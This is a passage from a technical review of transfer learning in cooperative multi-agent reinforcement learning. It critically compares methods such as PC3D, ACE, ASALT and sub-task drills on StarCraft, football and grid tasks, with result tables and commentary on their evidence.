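A population-invariant network avoids a maximum team size by not giving each teammate its own weights. It first splits the observation into entities, one block of numbers for each teammate or enemy, and passes every block through the same small encoder, $e_j = \phi(o_j)$. Adding an eighth marine means running the encoder once more.

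The network must next turn a variable number of encodings into an input of fixed length, and the usual tool is attention. Akman and Kucharski (2026), in *PC3D*, a method for teams whose size varies from one episode to the next, train a small fixed number $K$ of query vectors $q_k$. Each query scores every encoding and then takes a weighted average of them:

$$\alpha_{kj} = \frac{\exp(q_k^\top e_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l} \exp(q_k^\top e_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_k = \sum_j \alpha_{kj}\, e_j,$$

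where $d$ is the length of an encoding. The $K$ averages, laid end to end, have the same length for three agents or thirty, and the order of the agents makes no difference to them. In *PC3D* this summary feeds the critic. The actors read observations of a fixed length and learn to predict, from their own histories, the part of the team summary that concerns them.

The network outputs a separate score for attacking each enemy, computed by applying one shared function to the agent's own encoding and that enemy's encoding. With nine enemies, it outputs nine scores. If all agents also share one set of weights for their local policies, a larger team runs more copies of the same policy network.

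Akula and colleagues use attention differently, to fit a new task to an old network. They freeze the source team's networks and place a trainable adapter in front, which compresses the target observation to the source network's input length. They also discard the source network's last layer, so the two tasks can have different numbers of actions. This method produced the speedup described earlier for transfer from 3m to 8m.

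All of this lets a policy run on a team of a different size, but it may still perform badly there. Suppose one query has learned to pick out a badly wounded teammate, giving that marine a score of 2 and healthy ones a score of 0. With three marines, the wounded one gets $e^2/(e^2+2)$, or 79% of the weight. With eight, it gets 51%, because seven healthy marines dilute it. One marine is badly wounded in both cases, but with eight marines the later layers receive a summary unlike any produced in training. Averaging also discards the head count, since thirty identical marines yield the same average as three. Adding the encodings instead would preserve the count, but the totals would grow beyond the range the network has learned to handle.

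### From five marines to eight

In *ACE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022) ran a clean test of a policy trained at one team size and used at another. Their agents choose actions one at a time. For each possible action, an agent estimates the value of the state combined with that action and the choices already made, then takes the action with the highest value. When an agent chooses to attack an enemy, the network adds a learned vector to that enemy's encoding, so later agents can take the attack into account. This is much more centralised than the usual arrangement, because every decision uses what all units observe.

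Battles of every size have ten places for allies and eleven for enemies, and the unused places are left empty. A battle of five against six begins with five living allies and six living enemies in randomly chosen places, so that training uses every place.

The team of agents trained on 5m_vs_6m and then played five other marine maps without fine-tuning, from 4m_vs_5m up to 10m_vs_11m. It won 40% of its battles on 8m_vs_9m. A version of QMIX that shared all agents' observations transferred less well overall. For comparison, when Li and colleagues trained ACE directly on each map, it won every test battle on almost all of the eight SMAC maps they tried, including 5m_vs_6m.

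Li and colleagues then examined how the transferred marines behaved. They stood in a vertical line, as they had in the smaller battle, positioned themselves carefully and took turns drawing fire, and they often won with very little health left. Their mistake was in choosing targets. In 5m_vs_6m, the best pattern is for all five marines to shoot the same enemy. According to *ACE*, five marines can already kill an enemy at once, so when eight fire at the same one, three of the shots are wasted. Eight marines do best by splitting their fire between two enemies, as a team trained on 8m_vs_9m does. Li and colleagues attribute most of the gap between 40% and 100% to this difference.

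The optimal behaviour in the two battles is therefore partly the same. The source policy positions marines correctly but chooses the wrong targets, and because marines choose targets throughout the fight, the error recurs in every exchange of fire. The partial overlap was still enough for a win rate far above zero on the larger map with no training there. Because the test was zero-shot, it doesn't show how quickly fine-tuning would correct the choice of targets.

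They attribute the transfer to compensation, in which later agents adjust when earlier ones choose badly in an unfamiliar battle. The comparison with QMIX doesn't isolate that mechanism, because the two algorithms differ in other ways. Compensation should also have prevented the wasted shots, since the sixth marine to choose can see that five have already picked the same enemy. A likely reason it didn't is that no enemy in 5m_vs_6m ever had more than five attackers, so the network had no chance to learn that a sixth adds nothing.

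### Recomputing who does what

Three years earlier, Carion, Synnaeve and colleagues (2019), in *A Structured Prediction Approach for Generalization in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, had built the rule against wasted shots into the policy itself. They split a cooperative problem into assigning agents to tasks and carrying the tasks out. The second part is fixed in advance, for instance "move towards your target and shoot". A network learns to score how well agent $i$ suits task $j$, and a solver works out the best assignment afresh at every decision. They compared three solvers:

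- The greedy solver sends each agent to its highest-scoring task and ignores the others.
- The linear solver maximises the total score $\sum_{i,j} \beta_{ij} h_{ij}$, where $h_{ij}$ is the learned score and $\beta_{ij}$ is 1 if agent $i$ takes task $j$ and 0 otherwise. No agent may take two tasks, and no task may receive more than its capacity: $\sum_i \mu_{ij}\beta_{ij} \le u_j$.
- The quadratic solver keeps these limits and adds a learned score for each pair of tasks, so that it can favour spreading out or ganging up.

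In StarCraft, $u_j$ is the enemy's remaining health and $\mu_{ij}$ is the damage that unit $i$ does to it. If five marines are enough to kill one enemy, the limit pushes the other three towards another target. The firing pattern changes with the size of the team even though the learned part stays the same. The researchers supplied this limit themselves, so its success doesn't show that a network can learn it.

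The first test was a search-and-rescue game on a 16-by-16 grid, where ambulances pick up victims as fast as possible. The best combination used the quadratic solver and a network that scores each ambulance-victim pair separately. Trained with two ambulances and four victims, it needed 9.32 steps on average to clear a grid with five ambulances and ten victims. The same method trained at that size needed 9.36 steps, the rule "go to the nearest victim" needed 13.61, and a perfect planner needed 7.19. With eight ambulances and fifteen victims, it needed 7.85 steps, compared with 11.8 for the rule. Transfer to a smaller team also worked nearly as well as training at that size. After training with five ambulances, the method took 11.78 steps with two, compared with 11.55 when trained at the smaller size.

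An alternative scoring network read the whole map. With the quadratic solver, it was slightly better on the two-ambulance game it had trained on, at 11.44 steps, but it transferred less well. With the greedy solver, the network trained on two ambulances took 15.8 steps with eight, worse than the nearest-victim rule, and failed to finish 0.7% of the games. When trained on five ambulances instead, the same network and solver did much better with eight, at 8.60 steps. A map with eight ambulances looks unlike any map with two, whereas a single ambulance and a single victim look the same however many others there are.

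Results were less uniform in the StarCraft battles, which used the older game Brood War. The table gives average win rates with the scoring network that processes one pair at a time.

| Trained on | Tested on | Best hand-written rule | Greedy | Linear | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 v 10 marines | 10 v 10 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| | 5 v 5 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | 30 v 30 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
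| 15 v 17 wraiths | 15 v 17 | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
| | 60 v 67 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.72 |
| | 80 v 82 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.36 |
| 10 v 10 zerglings and hydralisks | 10 v 10 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| | 12 v 12 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.64 |

In battles between wraiths, flying units that don't collide, the quadratic solver learned to concentrate fire, and this carried over to battles four times the size. In battles between marines, which do collide, its win rate fell from 0.83 to 0.06 when the armies tripled in size, while the simpler linear solver still beat the hand-written rules. Carion and colleagues attribute the drop to the collisions, which make the choice of one target depend on the others. The quadratic solver did better than the linear one among wraiths, so neither is the safer choice in general.

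The win rates at different sizes aren't directly comparable because the difficulty varies with the balance of the armies, as we can see from the rule's score. Carion and colleagues also didn't train a team from scratch on the larger battles, so we don't know how 0.72 compares with what the same eighteen hours of training on 60 against 67 might have achieved.

The same division of labour can be used in the grid task with $5+3N$ numbers. One of the methods in *A Separation Principle for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* gives each agent a target before the episode starts. From then on, the agent's policy depends only on its own state and that target, so its input doesn't grow with the team. Transfer to a larger team then depends on which combinations of start and target the agents met in training, and the paper examines this effect across team sizes.

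### Bounds on the cost of losing or gaining an agent

The guarantee by Mahajan and colleagues described earlier covers a policy moved between teams with different capabilities. They also bound what happens to the best achievable return when an agent leaves. Agent $n$ has influence $a_n$ and capabilities $c_n$, and after it leaves, the remaining weights are scaled up to sum to 1 again. The optimal value then changes by at most

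$$a_n\,\frac{s_{max} + \gamma d V_{mid}}{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\,\Big\| \sum_{i<n} \frac{a_i c_i}{1-a_n} - c_n \Big\|_\infty .$$

The last factor is the largest gap in any capability between the departing agent and the weighted average of the remaining agents. A matching bound holds when an agent joins.

The formula gives zero if the departing agent is exactly average. In a team of eight identical marines, every marine is average, so by this bound the team loses nothing when one dies, although in the game it loses an eighth of its firepower. Since the model depends only on the weighted average of capabilities, five identical agents and eight identical agents are the same task. The result is about the mix of agents in a team, so it is of little help with the case in *ACE*, where the number of agents changes the best firing pattern.

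When the mix of capabilities does change, the bound can be too loose to use. Suppose one of five equally influential agents leaves, and it has all of one capability and none of a second, while the other four have the reverse. With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, and a best return near the maximum of 100, $V_{mid}$ is about 50 and the bound exceeds 2,000. Mahajan and colleagues also extend their results to tasks that are only approximately linear, by adding a term that grows with the deviation from linearity.

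Their experimental results were better than this example would suggest, though the setting was chosen to match the theory. In Fruit Forage, agents on an 8-by-8 grid gather fruit that is worth different amounts to different agents. After a million steps of QMIX training, the measured gaps were below the bounds, and fairly close to them for transferred policies and for a team that lost an agent. The loss from transfer varied during training. The researchers suggest that the copied policy becomes more specialised as source training continues, and so less useful elsewhere.

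They also tested standard algorithms on teams with unfamiliar combinations of members, using tasks that were not built to fit the linear model. In a hunting game with four predators, telling agents what their teammates could do helped QMIX when the team was a new combination of familiar types. When the types were new, agents without this information did slightly better. In StarCraft, the enemy army always mirrored the team, so a good team could win nearly every battle. The algorithms did best when only the units' accuracy varied, in which case concentrating fire is still the right tactic. When the mix of unit types changed, win rates were low even on combinations the algorithms had trained on.

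### Enlarging the centralised value function

If a team transfers only its actors, it has to train the critic or mixing network from scratch. In *Investigating transferability in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Artaud, Pina and colleagues (2025) studied transfer for value-based methods such as QMIX. They introduced a special case in which a centralised function moves to a new task without changing what it computes, and present it as a way to cut training time and allow zero-shot transfer. Artaud's doctoral thesis, *Knowledge decomposition towards generative multi-agent learning* (2025), includes this work in a wider analysis of how state encodings, action spaces and centralised training each affect transfer.

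Suppose the team's score is a weighted sum of five agents' scores, and the target task has eight agents. Copying the five weights and setting the three new ones to zero preserves the old function exactly, so training starts from a sensible estimate instead of a random one. But the new agents' actions then have no effect on the estimate, and their local policies can't learn from the team's score while their weights are zero. Equal weights for all eight would let the new agents learn at once, but would change the estimate. In 8m_vs_9m, even a perfectly preserved estimate would still be an estimate for five marines, who do best when they all fire at one enemy.

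### Several sizes at once, and very large teams

In 5m_vs_6m, "everybody shoots the same enemy" and "use only as many shots as the kill needs, then start on the next enemy" produce the same behaviour if it takes all five marines to make a kill. Both rules are then optimal, so training at that size alone does not distinguish them, but only the second extends to eight marines. This is again the difference between overlap and containment, since some but not all of the rules that are optimal for five marines carry over to eight.

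Akman and Kucharski's definition of the problem takes this into account. They call the set of agents active in an episode a roster, $r$, and ask for a policy generator $G$ that returns a joint policy for each roster in the task $E$. A generator is optimal if

$$G^*(E,r) \in \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi_r} J_r(\pi_r) \quad \text{for every roster } r,$$

where $J_r$ is the expected return with that roster. The joint policies for five and eight agents may be as different as they like, as long as one rule produces both. They train on some team sizes and test on others without further training. On three cooperative benchmarks, *PC3D* earned higher returns than MAPPO and two other baselines, both on the sizes in training and on new ones. When they removed parts of the method, the gains turned out to depend on agents learning to predict the team summary and learning how far to rely on it, and a stronger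 critic alone didn't explain them. These comparisons are between methods, so they don't measure how much a team gains from practising at several sizes.

*Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Lifelong Multi-Agent Path Finding with Shared Spatial Fields* (Choe, 2026) covers a much larger jump in team size. The agents are robots on a grid that receive a new destination whenever they reach the old one, and the score is the number of destinations reached per step. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on a map, computes one set of movement scores for each cell. All agents share these scores, and each combines them with the route to its own goal. A final allocation step adjusts the agents' choices when several choose the same cell. The network's computation grows with the area of the map, not the number of agents.

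Choe trained with at most 140 agents on small maps and ran the policies unchanged with up to 20,000. On six layouts with 10,000 agents, the agents reached about as many destinations as with the best competing method, or more, and the policies took under 10 milliseconds per step. In a warehouse, for example, the agents reached 42.31 destinations per step, against 42.79 with a planner that took 1.8 seconds per step.

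Such a jump is possible because a robot's best next move depends mostly on its route and nearby traffic. On a map large enough to spread them out, ten thousand robots face much the same local problem as a hundred on a small one. Marines are different because eight of them can all shoot the same enemy. Choe's policies fail where the local problem changes. Throughput falls abruptly at extreme densities, which Choe attributes to robots competing for cells and forming chains across large parts of the map, too long for the allocation step to resolve in its fixed number of iterations. Giving it more iterations recovered part of the loss. Obstacles also increase the coordination agents need. With 12,000 agents on a map with 20% of its cells blocked, policies trained without the allocation step reached 27.85 destinations per step instead of 54.47, while on a map with 10% blocked the loss was only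 2.4%.

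## Between combat scenarios that call for different coordination

When a team grows from five marines to eight, the marines still shoot from the same distance and standing in a line still helps. A team of zealots needs a different plan, because a zealot has to reach an enemy to hurt it. Akula and colleagues tested transfer across changes of this kind with their method, ASALT. They sorted their task pairs into three groups: pairs in which the length of an agent's observation changes, pairs in which they say it stays the same, and pairs they chose because they believed the two tasks need different coordination.

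### How ASALT reuses a source team

ASALT builds on lateral transfer. In *Lateral Transfer Learning for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed reusing features, the intermediate numbers a trained network computes before making a decision, instead of policies or recorded experience. In their method, MALT, a new network learns the target task while drawing on the features of pretrained networks. They say MALT has no strict requirements for the two tasks and avoids negative transfer even when the tasks are completely different. But Akula and colleagues say lateral methods usually need observations of the same length in both tasks.

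ASALT removes that limit. Suppose the source is 3m and the target is 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where eight units fight nine. In SMAC's default settings, each agent's observation grows from 30 numbers to 136, and the global state grows from 48 to 230. The method then works as follows:

1. Train a source team on 3m with MAPPO, and freeze its actors and critic so that their weights never change again.
2. Create a new actor for each of the eight target agents and a new shared critic, all with random weights. They read the target's observations and state directly.
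3. Put an observation adapter in front of each source actor. It separates the numbers about the agent itself from those about other units, encodes the first part with a simple layer and summarises the second with attention. Together the outputs have 30 numbers, so the source actor can process them.
4. Put a state adapter, a two-layer transformer, in front of the source critic to do the same for the global state.
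5. Run the frozen networks on these adapted inputs, and pass the outputs of their hidden layers to the matching layers of the new networks.
6. Train the adapters and the new networks together on the target task.

In its simplest form, a lateral connection changes layer $k$ of the new actor to

$$h_k = \sigma\Big(W_k h_{k-1} + \sum_j \alpha_{k,j}\, z_{k,j}\Big),$$

where $z_{k,j}$ is the output of layer $k$ in source actor $j$, $\alpha_{k,j}$ is a learned weight and $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. ASALT uses up to three source actors, which it selects by clustering, and a separate set of weights for the critic. It also normalises rewards, since two tasks may pay on different scales.

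This design doesn't require the two tasks to share optimal behaviour. If every $\alpha$ is zero, the new actor is an ordinary network learning from scratch, and a feature such as "this enemy is nearly dead" could help even if the right response to it differs between the tasks. The new actor also has its own untrained last layer, so the team starts by acting nearly at random. In the A/B game, that would let it avoid the problem in Target 2, where a copied team can't leave AA. The drawback is that ASALT has no zero-shot ability.

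ASALT's main competitor in the tests is LA-QTransformer. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Multiagent Transfer Learning With Coalition Pattern Decomposition*, designed it to transfer coordination as well as individual skill. Its policy network uses a transformer to handle any number of units. During training, a second transformer splits the team's coordination into coalition patterns at several levels and uses them to assign credit to each agent. LA-QTransformer learns action values, as QMIX does, while ASALT and the team trained from scratch use MAPPO.

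### Faster learning, similar final win rates

The table shows how many thousand target steps each method needed to reach 80% of its final return, with the final win rate in brackets. All figures are averages over ten training runs. A dash means that Akula and colleagues report no result.

| Source → target | ASALT | LA-QTransformer | Fine-tuning | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Different observation sizes** | | | | |
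| 3m → 8m | 54 (0.82) | 172 (0.81) | – | 510 (0.80) |
| 8m → 3m | 47 (0.94) | 142 (0.94) | – | 482 (0.96) |
| 3m → 10m_vs_11m | 380 (0.80) | 1,150 (0.75) | – | 1,250 (0.77) |
| 3m → 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 2,850 (0.72) | 4,170 (0.62) | – | 5,840 (0.66) |
| **Equal observation sizes** | | | | |
| 3s_vs_3z → 3s_vs_4z | 62 (0.95) | – | 291 (0.92) | 372 (0.95) |
| 3s_vs_3z → 3s_vs_5z | 89 (0.96) | – | 392 (0.91) | 417 (0.96) |
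| 8m → 8m_vs_9m | 990 (0.96) | – | 5,430 (0.91) | 5,840 (0.94) |
| **Different coordination** | | | | |
| 3m → 3s5z_vs_3s6z (again) | 290 (0.69) | 692 (0.46) | – | 584 (0.68) |
| 10m_vs_11m → corridor | 2,890 (0.89) | 11,810 (0.71) | – | 8,870 (0.89) |

ASALT reached the 80% mark two to ten times sooner than training from scratch, but its final win rates were about the same. The largest gain in final win rate was 0.06, for transfer from 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, and it was 0.01 in the second set of results for that pair.

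The speedup was about nine- or tenfold between 3m and 8m, five- or sixfold when the enemy gained one or two units, and two- or threefold on the rest. This roughly fits Akula and colleagues' view that the benefit depends on how mismatched the tasks are. But marines fight marines in both 3m and 10m_vs_11m, and the speedup between them (3.3) was hardly larger than the one from marines to zealots on corridor (3.1).

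The largest speedups disappear if the source steps count. In the table, a team needs about 482,000 steps to reach the 80% mark on 3m. Adding the 54,000 steps on 8m gives 536,000, slightly more than the 510,000 needed to learn 8m from scratch. Transfer helps more when the source is easy and the target is hard. Training on 10m_vs_11m and then on corridor takes about 4.1 million steps, less than half of the 8.9 million needed to learn corridor from scratch. These totals slightly understate the steps transfer needs, since a source team would normally train beyond the 80% mark.

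Each step on the target task takes more compute with ASALT, because it runs the source networks and adapters as well as the new networks. But in transfer from 3m to 8m, it converged in 27 hours, compared with 49 hours for training from scratch.

The source team's contribution is less clear. In the abstract of the published version, Akula and colleagues say that the observation adapter transfers individual skill and the state adapter transfers coordination. But from 3m to 8m, transferring only the actors gave a slightly better final win rate than transferring the critic too. They attribute this to the much larger state space of 8m, and say that transferring the critic still made early learning faster and more stable. The critic is not used after training, so it can transfer coordination only by changing what the actors learn.

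The adapters also give the ASALT team extra components, including attention over other units, which might speed up learning even without transfer. Replacing the source team's networks with random, untrained ones would separate this effect from the benefit of the source team's training, but none of the three ablations does this. One ablation shows how much depends on training in the target task. When Akula and colleagues trained the adapters beforehand and then froze them, the team needed 316,000 steps in the transfer from 3m to 8m, fewer than from scratch but far more than with joint training. Joint training took 72,000 steps in that experiment and 54,000 in the main one, and Akula and colleagues don't explain the difference.

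### Why plain fine-tuning gained so little

Plain fine-tuning barely beat training from scratch. From 3s_vs_3z to 3s_vs_5z, it needed 392,000 steps compared with 417,000, or 6% fewer. It needed 7% fewer from 8m to 8m_vs_9m and 22% fewer from 3s_vs_3z to 3s_vs_4z. The fine-tuned teams ended 0.03 to 0.05 lower, which is close to the variation between runs, but they were lower on all three pairs.

Even the small savings may partly come from the threshold problem described earlier, because Akula and colleagues don't say whose final reward the 80% refers to. If it refers to each team's own, a fine-tuned team that ends at 0.91 had a lower threshold to reach than a team that ends at 0.96.

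Another problem is that the scenarios in each pair have different observation sizes in standard SMAC, where every enemy adds to an agent's observations and actions. A stalker observes 36 numbers and has 9 actions in 3s_vs_3z, but observes 48 numbers and has 11 actions in 3s_vs_5z. *Episodic Memory Temporal Consistency for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists 11 actions for 3s_vs_5z. Akula and colleagues don't describe how they made the sizes match.

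They may have padded the smaller map with zeros, just as *Open-ended Multi-agent Autocurricula via Visual Inspection of Policies with Multi-modal LLMs* (2026) pads every map up to the size of 27m_vs_30m. If so, the weights for the fourth and fifth zealot received only zeros in the source task and were not trained. The fine-tuned stalkers would then have to learn about two of their five enemies from scratch. The ACE experiment with marines avoided this by putting units in random places during training.

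Lateral transfer did much better on the same three pairs. MALT reached the 80% mark in 117,000 steps on 3s_vs_4z, 141,000 on 3s_vs_5z and 2.41 million on 8m_vs_9m, two to three times faster than training from scratch. Its final win rates, like those of fine-tuning, were slightly below the baseline. This suggests that drawing on an old network while training a new one can be more useful than starting from a copy of the old one, even when the two maps look very similar.

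### Football and particle worlds

Akula and colleagues also tested ASALT outside StarCraft, comparing it only with training from scratch. In Google Research Football, transfer from five-a-side to eleven-a-side games reached the 80% mark in 38 million steps, compared with 77 million from scratch. Transfer from the drill with three attackers against a defender and a goalkeeper to a full five-a-side game took 11 million steps, compared with 40 million.

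They count the move from the drill to the full game as a negative-transfer pair because the players have to change the coordination they learned. But attackers in a full game also need to get past defenders and score, so some of the behaviour learned in the drill may well be useful there.

The other tests used the Multi-Particle Environment, a set of simple two-dimensional worlds in which agents are moving dots. In Simple Spread, the agents work together to cover a set of landmarks. In Simple Tag, a group of agents chases a faster prey.

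| Source → target | ASALT | From scratch | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 2 landmarks → 5 landmarks | 324 | 2,145 | 6.6 |
| Simple Tag, prey speed 1 → speed 2 | 4,749 | 22,247 | 4.7 |
| Simple Spread → Simple Tag | 8,487 | 18,147 | 2.1 |

Akula and colleagues give these figures as environment steps, but they may be episodes. An episode in this environment usually lasts 25 steps, so 324 steps would be about 13 episodes, which is very little practice for a neural network. The ratios are the same in either unit.

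The speedup was smallest, but still present, when the team moved from covering landmarks to chasing prey. Without results for any other transfer method, these pairs don't show whether ordinary reuse would have done harm. Akula and colleagues left out final rewards for the particle worlds because all methods ended at about the same level, and for football they report only steps.

### Evidence for negative transfer

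The clearest sign of negative transfer appears in transfer from 10m_vs_11m to corridor. LA-QTransformer needed 11.8 million steps to reach the 80% mark, while training from scratch needed 8.9 million. Its final win rate was also lower, at 0.71 compared with 0.89. That difference is several times the standard deviation, which is 0.05 for LA-QTransformer and 0.04 for training from scratch.

However, this comparison changes the learning algorithm as well as the source of the skills. The team trained from scratch used MAPPO, so we don't know whether LA-QTransformer would also have ended near 0.71 if it had learned corridor without a source. Corridor is one of the five maps Samvelyan and colleagues classed as "super hard". Among the algorithms they tested, only QMIX made meaningful progress on any of the five, and it did so on two. They suspected the difficulty lay in exploration.

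LA-QTransformer finished within 0.02 of MAPPO on the three pairs where marines fought marines, which supports the negative-transfer explanation. But those targets are much easier than corridor, so a weakness of the algorithm on hard maps wouldn't show there.

Akula and colleagues also adapted three single-agent methods, DANN, CORAL and CycleGAN, which learn to make data from one domain resemble data from another. They paired each target agent with the most similar source agent and transferred between the two. On corridor, these methods learned about as fast as the team trained from scratch but ended between 0.75 and 0.77, again well below 0.89. They did similar harm between marine maps. From 3m to 10m_vs_11m, they ended between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.77 from scratch, and needed three to four times as many steps. If conflicting coordination were the main cause of the harm, transfer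 between the marine maps should have done less of it.

The paper reports results for the other pair in this group, 3m to 3s5z_vs_3s6z, twice, with step counts in millions in one place and hundreds of thousands in the other. The digits are identical for training from scratch (5.84) and nearly identical for ASALT (2.85 and 2.9), so one of the units is almost certainly a mistake. Millions is more plausible because the easier 10m_vs_11m takes 1.25 million steps from scratch.

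Correcting the unit doesn't reconcile LA-QTransformer's results. On the pairs with different observation sizes, it learned 29% faster than the team trained from scratch and ended at 0.62, compared with that team's 0.66. On the negative-transfer pairs, it learned 18% slower and ended at 0.46, compared with 0.68 for the team trained from scratch. The gap between 0.62 and 0.46 is four times the standard deviation of either figure, too large to be chance over ten runs, and Akula and colleagues don't explain it. CORAL did better on the negative-transfer pairs, ending at 0.62 compared with 0.54 on the pairs with different observation sizes.

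Whether this pair shows negative transfer therefore depends on which results are used, so it can't support the claim that transfer between scenarios with different coordination does harm. The missing control matters most for corridor, the remaining case. The simplest test would be to fine-tune a MAPPO marine team on corridor and compare it with MAPPO trained from scratch, but Akula and colleagues report plain fine-tuning only for the pairs they describe as having equal sizes.

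The results for ASALT are more consistent. On both pairs of scenarios, and in both versions of the repeated pair, it learned faster than a team trained from scratch, and its final performance was at least as good. It's fair to say ASALT did no harm there, but there is much less evidence that it prevented harm another method would have caused.

*GCT-MARL* (Animesh, Perepu and Dey, 2026) also reports much faster convergence than training from scratch when skills are transferred between armies from different StarCraft factions or between armies with mixed unit types. Perepu and Dey worked on ASALT as well.

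### What each map requires

Akula and colleagues say that the optimal policy in 3m is to hit and run, whereas 3s_vs_3z needs focused fire and well-timed retreats, and that the two policies may conflict. They don't measure whether these policies are optimal or test transfer between the two maps, and they give no comparable analysis of the pairs they did test.

The account by Samvelyan and colleagues fits these descriptions poorly. They call kiting, which is close to hit-and-run, the only winning strategy in 3s_vs_5z. Marines fighting marines have less to gain from running than stalkers fighting zealots, because they don't outrange their opponents. Samvelyan and colleagues also treat focused fire as crucial across the benchmark, which would make it something the maps share.

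Sorting pairs by observation size can also hide a change in tactics. Akula and colleagues list the move from three zealots to five among the pairs with equal sizes. But in 3s_vs_5z, the stalkers have to kite for at least 100 steps, and the reward comes late. If three stalkers can beat three zealots by standing and shooting, then facing five requires a new skill. That would fit the fine-tuning results, which show a saving of 22% of the training steps with four zealots and only 6% with five, but nobody has checked which tactics the source team had learned.

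The source team may also have memorised particular trajectories instead of learning to fight in general. *Offline Multi-agent Continual Cooperation via Skill Partition and Reuse* (2026) notes that the original SMAC maps lead algorithms to do this, because the armies always start in the same positions with the same units. Memorised trajectories are of little use on any other map, even one that calls for similar tactics.

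Researchers could measure how similar two tasks are before transferring between them. *Value Function Transfer for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based on N-Step Returns* defines this similarity using the returns an agent collects over a fixed number of steps, which takes less computation than earlier measures for deciding what to transfer.

A more direct method is to run the source team in the target task and count its wins. *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (2026) did this with teams trained on two stalkers and three zealots (2s3z) and tested on three stalkers and five zealots (3s5z), each against an identical army. MAPPO and QMIX teams won every battle on the smaller map but couldn't transfer to the larger one, because the number of actions depends on the number of enemies. A network that ranks the agents in random order and uses the ranking to mask part of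 their attention won 49.7% of the larger battles without further training.

When the researchers removed the mask, the win rate fell to zero, although the two maps were the same. A high zero-shot win rate is therefore good evidence that two tasks share useful behaviour, but a low one may only mean that the network couldn't transfer the shared behaviour.

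## From practising parts of a task to doing the whole

The transfers between battles went from one complete task to another. A source task can also be part of the target, as when footballers practise attacking and defending separately before they play a match. The drills and the match share optimal behaviour more or less by design, but only in some situations and for some players. Two attackers who practise near the opponents' goal learn their own part of what the team should do there, but the defenders, who weren't at that drill, don't learn theirs.

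Fosong, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained teams in this way in *Learning Complex Teamwork Tasks Using a Given Sub-task Decomposition*. In their motivating example, two attackers practise scoring while two defenders and a goalkeeper practise stopping attacks. The five then continue training together in five-a-side matches. A person chooses the drills in advance. The aim is to reach a given return in the full game in as few steps as possible, including the steps spent in the drills.

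### Three games and their drills

Fosong and colleagues designed Chainball to resemble football but take little compute to run. The pitch is a row of 11 states, and play starts in the middle one, state 6. At each step, four players each choose one of four actions, which makes 256 joint actions. Each state has a table giving the probability that each joint action moves the team one state forward. In each table, one joint action has a probability of 0.8, and the others have random values between 0 and 0.5. A team that fails to move forward falls back by one or more states. Moving forward from state 11 scores a goal, worth +1, and falling back from state 1 concedes one, worth −1.

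An untrained team chooses its moves at random, so it moves forward about a quarter of the time. Scoring straight from kick-off takes six forward moves in a row, which happens about once in 4,000 attempts, so the team concedes often and almost never scores.

Each drill has two players and only 16 joint actions. The defence drill covers states 1 to 5, and the attack drill covers states 7 to 11. Fosong and colleagues set the tables so that the defenders' best actions in states 1 to 4 and the attackers' best actions in states 8 to 11 are the same in the drills as in the full game. In all other states, the players have to learn something different from what they learned in the drill. Only two players' actions matter in states 5 and 7, to make the full game a little easier.

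This version of Overcooked differs from the onion-soup game described earlier. The tomato starts in the right half of the kitchen, and the chopping board and plate are in the left half, so the cook on the right has to pass the tomato across. The cook on the left chops it, plates it and passes the plate back for the cook on the right to serve. One drill teaches chopping and plating, starting with the tomato already on the central counter. The other teaches serving, starting with the plated tomato there. Neither drill teaches the two passes, and the full game gives no reward for them.

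VMAS Football is a two-dimensional football simulation with simple physics and no goalkeepers. The opponents follow a hand-written policy, and the only rewards are +1 for scoring and −1 for conceding. In all three games, every player can observe the whole state, so none of the difficulties that follow are caused by hidden information.

### Sixteen merged teams

For each drill, Fosong and colleagues trained four sub-teams from different random starts. They then paired every sub-team from one drill with every sub-team from the other, making 16 merged teams. Players who had trained together stayed together, so they kept any convention they had settled on.

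Each player kept its actor and critic, and the merged team then trained on the full game with independent PPO (IPPO), a method related to MAPPO in which each agent learns separately with its own critic. In Chainball, the researchers ran each fine-tuning three times, for 48 runs in total. They compared the merged teams with teams trained from scratch using IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX.

In football, the merged teams found a solution in far fewer steps than any team trained from scratch, even counting the steps spent on drills. In Chainball, they ended with a higher return than any team trained from scratch but did not reach the maximum. In Overcooked, they did better than IPPO and MAPPO, which learned nothing in any of their 16 runs, but worse than QMIX trained from scratch.

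The drills helped in Overcooked, so the result isn't negative transfer. The fair baseline for a team fine-tuned with IPPO is IPPO from scratch, which never learned the task. Switching to QMIX helped more than the drills did. QMIX stores past games and trains on them repeatedly, so it can learn a lot from one lucky success, whereas PPO algorithms such as IPPO discard their data after each update. That may be why QMIX did better, but Fosong and colleagues didn't test this.

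The football result is weaker evidence about cooperation than it looks. Fosong and colleagues observed that a team can do well if one player learns to dodge the opponents and score, while the others defend on the rare occasions they need to. So the drills may have transferred one player's dribbling more than teamwork. The researchers also tuned IPPO's settings on the attack drill, but say they lacked the computing power to tune the MAPPO and QMIX baselines for football.

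### Stuck on the second-best joint action

The merged teams in Chainball often settled on Pareto-dominated equilibria, like the copied team that can't leave AA in the A/B game. A joint action in Chainball is an equilibrium if none of the 12 joint actions that differ from it in one player's choice has a higher chance of moving forward. With tables filled at random, about 19 of the 255 inferior joint actions in a typical state are equilibria, and a team can get stuck at any of them.

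Fosong and colleagues checked whether each fine-tuned team's most likely joint action in each state was the best one. The table shows results for the last two states before the goal. The counts are calculated from the percentages they report.

| | State 10 | State 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that favoured an inferior joint action | 11 of 48 (23%) | 26 of 48 (54%) |
| Of these, Pareto-dominated equilibria | 10 (91%) | 15 (58%) |
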